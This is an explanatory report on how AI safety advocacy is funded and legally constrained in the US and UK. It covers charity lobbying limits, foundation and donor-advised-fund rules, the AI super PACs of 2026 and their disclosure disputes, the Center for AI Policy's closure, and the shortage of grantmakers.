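Contact with government agencies is particularly useful because presidents have made much of American AI policy by executive order. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter to a charity that the restrictions on lobbying don't apply to attempts to influence regulations or other non-legislative policy. A charity could therefore send the National Security Agency a long critique of the agency's hacking benchmark without using any of its lobbying allowance. The main exception is contact meant mainly to influence legislation that the officials are helping to write.

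A charity can involve Congress in an agency's decision without lobbying. The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) gives the example of an organisation that asks a congresswoman to write to an agency about proposed rules. This is not direct lobbying, because the rules are not legislation.

Research can reach a firm conclusion about a bill and still count as non-partisan analysis. It has to present the facts fully enough for readers to make up their own minds. The charity can't send it only to people on one side of the issue or use it to tell readers to contact their legislators.

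A charity's later use of a report can also turn the cost of preparing it into a lobbying expense. In another of the eCFR's examples, an organisation sends 50 people a report that takes a view on a bill. Two months later it sends the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The costs of the report and the letter then both count as grassroots lobbying. Only report costs from the six months before the appeal count, and a charity can usually avoid counting them by first distributing the report widely without the appeal.

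The exception for technical advice applies only when a committee or other legislative body requests the advice in writing and the answer is available to all its members. A chip expert who receives such a request can testify in favour of a bill without using the charity's lobbying allowance. If an aide to one senator asks the same question by email, the expert can still explain how chip tracking works, but an answer that supports the bill will usually count as lobbying.

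Charities must also follow a separate disclosure law, which defines lobbying differently. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, a guide from the law firm Venable, explains that this law covers contact with senior executive officials about regulations and executive orders, but not testimony to a congressional committee. Pressing a senior White House official to change an executive order can therefore count as lobbying only under the disclosure law, while unrequested testimony can count only under tax law. An organisation may have to register if an employee spends more than a fifth of their time on lobbying as the disclosure law defines it.

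Britain has no equivalent of the $1 million cap. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets them campaign to change the law if this furthers their charitable purpose, and a charity can put most of its resources into such a campaign for a time. But campaigning can't become the reason the charity exists, and a charity can't support a party or candidate. A group founded solely to get an AI bill through Parliament would therefore need another legal form, and its donors would lose the tax relief on gifts to charities. In the year before a general election, organisations that spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning must also register with the Electoral Commission.

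### How a foundation can support a charity that lobbies

A private foundation can't use the expenditure test. If it lobbies, it owes an initial tax of 20 per cent of what it spends on lobbying, and its managers can owe 5 per cent, according to *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers*. The 20 per cent tax also applies if the foundation earmarks a grant to a charity for lobbying, meaning that the two have agreed, orally or in writing, that the charity will use the money that way.

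The simplest lawful route is a general support grant, which the charity can spend on any of its work. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, the foundation owes no tax on an unearmarked grant, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. The lobbying still counts towards the charity's own allowance.

A foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying. The foundation needs a budget signed by an officer of the charity, and its grant can't exceed the budget for non-lobbying work. For example, if a $1 million project on chip security includes $300,000 of lobbying, one foundation can give up to $700,000. It doesn't have to consider what other foundations give, so two foundations could each give $500,000 and together pay for the whole project.

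If the charity then spends more on lobbying than it planned, the foundation still owes no tax for that year. But the foundation now has a reason to doubt the charity's next budget. If it makes a second payment and the charity again spends more on lobbying than planned, the foundation may owe tax.

Many foundations are stricter than the law requires. Alliance for Justice complains in *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021) that many grant agreements forbid public charities to spend any of the money on influencing legislation. The IRS requires such a clause only when the grantee isn't a public charity. Funders who don't use the budget method often add a ban to protect themselves from the tax, according to Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023).

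These clauses can keep a charity's lobbying well below the legal limit. Suppose a charity spends $5 million a year, of which $4.8 million comes from grants that ban lobbying. It can lawfully spend $400,000 on lobbying but has only $200,000 available for it. Another $1 million in grants with the same ban would not increase that amount. Removing the ban from one large grant agreement would let the charity spend the full $400,000, at no extra cost to the funder.

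Foundations can also fund social welfare organisations, but only for charitable work such as research. They must forbid the organisation from using the money for lobbying, get reports on how it spent the money, and make all reasonable efforts to ensure that none went on lobbying.

### Can donor-advised funds pay for advocacy?

Many wealthy people give through a donor-advised fund, an account run by a public charity called a sponsor. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants years later. The donor can't then take the money back to support a candidate or a lobbying campaign.

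The law allows these funds to give to social welfare organisations, but under section 4966 of the tax code, the sponsor owes tax on such a grant unless the money is for a charitable purpose and the sponsor monitors how the recipient spends it. A fund could therefore pay a social welfare organisation to study AI accidents, but a grant towards its general budget, which might pay for election adverts, would be very hard to justify. Many sponsors make grants only to public charities to avoid the monitoring.

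A donor can still recommend an unrestricted grant to a public charity that lobbies. The sponsor may also be able to earmark a grant for lobbying if it uses its own allowance. The IRS letter confirms this for community foundations, many of which run donor-advised funds. But a large sponsor that has chosen the expenditure test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, shared among all its donors.

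### What a donor loses without the tax deduction

A social welfare organisation can lobby without limit, so it is the obvious place for a full-time lobbying team. But its donors can't deduct their gifts, so each dollar they give costs them more than a deductible dollar would.

Take a donor who earns $10 million in 2026, pays the top federal tax rate of 37 per cent and gives $1 million to a public charity. Under rules that took effect that year, the first 0.5 per cent of the donor's income given to charity earns no deduction, and each remaining dollar saves at most 35 cents in tax. Leaving out state taxes, the gift costs:

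$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $50,000) = $667,500

The same gift to a social welfare organisation costs the full $1 million, which is $332,500 more. If the donor has already given $50,000 to other charities that year, the whole gift to the charity is deductible and the difference rises to $350,000. In that case, a donor willing to give up $650,000 after tax could give $1 million to a charity or $650,000 to a social welfare organisation.

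Many new donors will probably give shares in AI companies instead of cash. They can generally avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares directly to either a charity or a social welfare organisation, so if they choose the latter, they still mainly lose the deduction. A donor whose gifts to charity already exceed that year's deduction limit may lose little or nothing.

The deduction is a poor reason to choose a charity if the donor mainly wants to pay for lobbying. To get $400,000 of lobbying from a charity that spends $5 million a year, donors have to fund its whole budget, which costs them $3.25 million after tax even if every dollar is deductible. A social welfare organisation could do the same lobbying for $400,000. The charity is the better choice for a donor who also values its research.

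### Two networks outside the charitable limits

By 2026, both sides of the American debate over AI rules had raised large sums outside the charitable system to spend on politics. They spent much of this money through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, runs adverts about legislation and doesn't have to name its donors,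 according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Public First Action, its main opponent, is a social welfare organisation that supports stronger safeguards. Its leaders are former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It has three affiliated super PACs, one for each party and one that supports both. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

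Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). In April the company told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Many journalists had assumed that this gift would pay for election adverts. The second gift has a similar restriction, which also covers state and local elections.

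Even with unrestricted money, a social welfare organisation can't make campaigning for candidates its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent $80 million, it would normally have to keep election work below $40 million.

Education and election work can be hard to tell apart, however. One of the group's adverts said that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advert praised Gottheimer but didn't tell anyone how to vote, so tax law doesn't necessarily treat it as campaigning.

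The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House of Representatives. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Stan puts Public First's spending in support of Bores at about $15 million, while Citation Needed's online tracker, *Public First*, shows $13.2 million. The lower figure fits better with the combined $21.3 million that Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in campaign finance records for both networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

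Other results show little sign that the money decided many races. Most Republicans either side backed in November's closest races lost. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. But the results are weak evidence about how well the adverts worked, because these groups chose which races to enter, and the economy or the president's popularity may have mattered far more than AI.

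Still, the networks show how quickly money can produce political activity when the law allows it. Public First Action was less than a year old when it reported raising $80 million. It could spend that money without first training rare specialists, because advertising firms and airtime are for sale. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates during the 2026 election cycle, so the lack of a tax deduction has not deterred every donor.

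### Who paid for the adverts?

Public First Action has been criticised most for hiding its donors while asking AI companies to be more transparent. Public records list donors who give directly to a super PAC, but when someone gives through Public First Action, the records list only the group.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated in April 2026 that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. Anthropic's gift was restricted, so the money must have come from other donors. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is unlikely to be hostile to the cause.

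A later case drew sharper criticism. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino politicians. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary and $1 million opposing his rival. Its online adverts appeared to be about immigration, drug prices and voting rights instead of AI. Under the reporting schedule, the fund didn't have to disclose the gift until after the vote. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* notes that this was legal. Public First Action replied that the fund had chosen the adverts itself.

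Leading the Future was more open about its donors, because its super PAC named them all. But donors to Build American AI can stay anonymous, and Brockman gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it isn't involved in the elections. Anthropic's staff also give personally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's money as part of the same problem. It calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-disclosing groups before the midterms, and it calls for stronger disclosure rules. Some critics suspect that Anthropic supports regulations that would help its business. Anthropic answers that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

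Donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since OpenAI has subpoenaed an advocacy group for the names of its funders. One of Public First's named donors, the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, told Transformer that using a non-profit in this way seemed "pretty standard". Public First could answer much of the criticism by paying for election adverts only with money from people who agree to be named, though it would probably raise less.

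## How far are the gaps the result of funders' own choices?

Charities could lawfully lobby much more than they do, and social welfare organisations can lobby without limit, so the law explains only part of the shortage of advocates. Some people in the field argue that many gaps persist because funders decline to pay for the work, and that "lack of talent" is often a polite name for this decision. If they are right, such gaps should start to close soon after funders start paying for the work.

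### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The best documented case is the Center for AI Policy, a social welfare organisation that tried to persuade Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including three government relations specialists, each with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill.

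Its main proposal was a model bill requiring private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate.

In May 2025 the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a funding appeal that listed what the group had done in under two years. Staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted their edits to draft bills. The group was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

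It is hard to tell how much this achieved. None of the edited bills passed, and outsiders can't judge the edits because Green-Lowe could not name the three offices without breaking Washington's norms. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knows what impact the group had.

The group needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Its annual budget was about 0.3 per cent of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. But eight potential donors, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, had turned it down, and it closed later that year. According to Green-Lowe, none of the eight offered a specific criticism of its work. They said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that they had heard the group was not worth funding.

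A year earlier, in 2024, the group had found hiring harder than fundraising. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting each new employee, and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Within about a year, the group's main constraint changed from talent to funding, mainly because its reputation fell among a small number of donors.

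The donors may have had good reasons. The former employee concedes that the group hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and never settled on a clear direction, and that two founding members left early. The employee had at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The director thinks donors read far too much into the departure of one well-connected co-founder.

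Both accounts come from insiders who wanted the group to survive, and the donors have not published theirs. The eight refusals are weaker evidence against the group than they look, because these donors talk to each other and one bad report could have caused several of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported the group more than once. The case shows that experienced lobbyists can lose their jobs for lack of a fairly small sum, though a better-run group might have kept its donors.

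Some commenters suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a counterexample. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, but it has funded groups that want to pause AI development.

### How much money goes to advocacy?

The former employee roughly estimated that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, meaning lobbying and similar work by social welfare organisations. They looked through published grants, without adding them all up, and judged that less than 2 per cent of the money went to such work, then raised the figure to allow for unpublished grants and individual donors. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 2.5 per cent, which would be $20 million a year if total funding were $800 million.

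The employee was 90 per cent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 per cent, which is $8 million to $120 million of an $800 million total. That total was also a guess, from a range of $400 million to $2 billion.

Unpublished grants are a serious problem for this estimate because some funders say they might not disclose grants for political advocacy. In an invented example, funders spend 2 per cent of $600 million in published grants and 10 per cent of $200 million in unpublished grants on advocacy. The true share is then 4 per cent, twice the share in the published grants.

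Another critic looked through 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 and found only three for policy work, to RAND, IAPS and Training for Good, which runs a policy fellowship. A reader named five more grants of over $1 million each, including ones to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The critic admitted searching the list for the word "policy". The five extra grants bring the count to at least eight, or 5 per cent of the total. This count doesn't account for the size of each grant, and it leaves out a second Coefficient Giving fund. Manifund counted 226 grants when it included that fund.

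The critic's narrower point is better supported. All eight grants seem to have gone to charities or to projects that charities host. The critic found only one grant to a social welfare organisation in the database, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. But charities can lobby too, so the recipients' legal form doesn't show how much advocacy they do.

A count of staff shows a similar pattern. The Center for AI Policy's director counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The director used job titles on public websites and LinkedIn. The count left out the Center's own ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. The director also calculated a ratio of about 2.8 by assuming that researchers spend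 a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals.

Outsiders can't easily check the list of names, because the director did not publish it; some organisations prefer to keep a low profile. But the list would have to contain very large errors for there to be as many advocates as researchers.

The director argues that a field with few advocates should train more of them before it hires more researchers, because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. The director compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to 1,000 carpenters because each of them works a little more efficiently, but almost useless to a single carpenter, who can build only a couple of houses a year however neatly the plots are marked out.

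This argument is convincing for a report that recommends a law, since somebody has to take the report to Congress. It is weaker for research that people can use without an advocate, such as a better test for dangerous capabilities, which an AI company or a government testing centre can adopt directly.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example from 1991 of research that led to a law. Ash Carter and colleagues had written a report on the nuclear arsenal of the disintegrating Soviet Union, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states decommission their nuclear weapons. The research led to a law partly because the foundation's president had access to the senators and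 Carter helped to draft the bill, so the example also supports paying people to do what the Center for AI Policy did.

### Why funders are cautious

Research that fails usually wastes only time and money, whereas bad advocacy can leave the field worse off than if nobody had tried.

One danger is that people come to associate AI safety with one party, which may lead politicians in the other to oppose it whatever the evidence. Another is that advocates may win a bad law and be unable to get rid of it, since Congress has historically averaged less than one full repeal per two-year session. A clumsy group could also use up the little attention officials have to spare. The Center's director guessed that an average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, which is about one meeting.

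Advocates have replies to each of these. AI companies are already spending heavily on politics, so the issue may polarise even if safety groups stay away. A group can also reduce the risk by working with both parties. A bill can include an expiry date, so that a bad law lapses unless Congress renews it. Advocates also think one good meeting makes an official more willing to accept the next. Congressman Bill Foster, for example, visited a day of AI demonstrations that the Center organised and later attended other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, because a congressman who agrees to spend half an hour at such an event is probably already interested.

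Few funders refuse to fund any advocacy at all, though these replies work well against those that do. Most funders have made at least a small advocacy grant, and they mainly disagree about how good a group has to be. The former employee accepts that advocates should meet a higher standard than researchers but thinks funders have set it too high.

Funders can answer that there are few advocates they trust to be careful, partly because newcomers have few ways in. But funders' high standards make this shortage worse over time. People usually earn trust as lobbyists by working as lobbyists, so if funders pay only for proven lobbyists, few others get the chance. Rejecting an average group this year may contribute to a real lack of talent five years later.

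Donors also worry about their own reputations. One government relations professional who knew the Center's director said press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. Small donations from many people would reduce that risk, but collecting them is slow.

Some gaps come directly from a donor's preferences. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks by January 2025, when Republicans took control of both the White House and Congress. It was later willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. These decisions did not reflect changes in the supply of conservative policy experts. This is a clearer case than the Center's closure, because the foundation ruled out a whole category of work regardless of any one group's quality.

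### Too few people to give the money away

A funder that wants to pay for more advocacy still needs somebody to find good groups and check them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. Manifund gives higher staff numbers for summer 2026, probably because it includes people in other roles. The table compares Manifund's staff numbers with the amounts it then expected each funder to give. Manifund later revised its figures for Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

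| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | Expected giving in 2026 ($ million) | Giving per staff member ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | 350 | 27 |
| Macroscopic | 8 | 100 | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | 30 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | 250 | 125 |

The OpenAI Foundation's two people would each have to give away more than $330,000 a day. They could do this with a few very large grants, but they would have little time to look for small groups.

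In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Because of the shortage, Coefficient Giving also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing new projects and finding founders for them.

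Funders can also lose a project by deciding too slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving paid them to start a new organisation instead, and one of its grantmakers thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the guide is not an independent source for this account.

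One reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was so severe. The reader divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker, or only about three organisations if the average organisation has ten staff. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the calculation should include everyone who would work on AI safety if funded, and that creating a new organisation takes much longer than renewing a grant.

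The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the staff shortage depends partly on the standard funders set for their grants. Coefficient Giving could spend its money faster if it accepted weaker projects. According to 80,000 Hours, the funder aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A lower target would require less investigation and fewer grantmakers, but it would also waste more money.

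A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts advocacy groups more than research groups. A grantmaker can judge a research group by its papers, but may have to ask congressional staff in confidence whether a lobbyist is any good. Suppose, for illustration, that renewing a research grant takes 20 hours and vetting a new lobbying group takes 100. A grantmaker with 1,000 hours could then renew 50 grants or vet ten new groups. A busy grantmaker who wants to get money out will be tempted to choose the renewals, even without any bias against advocacy.

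The Center's director also suspects that funders are biased. In 2025 the director looked up the careers of staff at five large AI safety funders and found only one clear expert in political advocacy, five others who might qualify, and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each possible expert as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 per cent of one, the director arrived at the equivalent of five political experts, compared with 19 researchers. People tend to see the value of work like their own, so this imbalance could lead funders to favour research.

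*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a defence of these hiring choices from a grantmaker who had started the job early in their own career. The grantmaker argued that experienced advocates rarely find out which of their actions made a difference and often disagree with each other, so their experience may teach them less than one would expect. Senior people are also scarce throughout the field, so moving one into grantmaking leaves a gap elsewhere. But if people who have lobbied for ten years can't tell what works, a funder who has never lobbied has little basis for rejecting nearly every group.

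### What happened when funders changed course

Several funders tried to fix these problems between late 2025 and autumn 2026, which gives a partial test of how quickly the gaps close when funders want them to.

Some funders managed to hire more grantmakers. Longview went from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Hiring was clearly difficult, since Coefficient Giving filled fewer posts than it had planned, but a determined funder could still expand its team substantially within a year.

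Coefficient Giving also recruited people who know politics. In December 2025 it advertised for a programme officer to help AI governance groups improve their strategic communications. The following July it announced a new head of American AI policy in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney, who had co-founded the think tank IFP, began building a team of grantmakers and policy specialists. This recruitment answers part of the complaint about researchers judging political work. It doesn't necessarily mean more money for lobbying, because Watney described philanthropy's role as having well-vetted ideas ready and thoughtful people present to debate them.

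Regranting lets a funder give money away with fewer full-time staff by giving budgets to trusted people outside the organisation, who choose the grants themselves. Through regranting and its open platform, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with the equivalent of one full-time employee. That is slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving listed, but Manifund's came to only about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each.

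Two newer programmes also make quick decisions with few staff. Lightcone Commons plans to give $20 million in 2026 with two staff and four application rounds a year. BlueDot Impact, which mainly runs training courses, expects to give about $4 million. These two sums and Manifund's expected $6 million make up less than 2 per cent of the money that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Such programmes can help a new group start, but they would have to grow a great deal to relieve the large funders.

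Money for political work grew much faster. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action had raised $80 million, four times what the Center's former employee thought the whole field spent on advocacy in a year. This is good evidence that a lack of money had been holding back at least some kinds of advocacy.

But much of the new money paid for adverts and election campaigns. Adverts can reach a million voters without staff who can explain an audit requirement to a committee's lawyer.

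The Center's closure left a more specific gap. Its former employee wanted a successor that would talk openly about catastrophic risk and promote ambitious laws, and a separate organisation to train new advocates. Several people were excited about a successor. ControlAI now does part of that work and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries. A few new fellowships also offer some training in advocacy, but it is less clear whether these efforts have created many permanent jobs for people who want to lobby.

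A funder could find out fairly cheaply whether good lobbyists are available. Hiring ten people at the Center's old rates would cost about $1.6 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving expected to give away on an average day in 2026. The funder could advertise the posts at market salaries, ask experienced congressional staff to help judge the applicants, and publish how many were good enough to hire.
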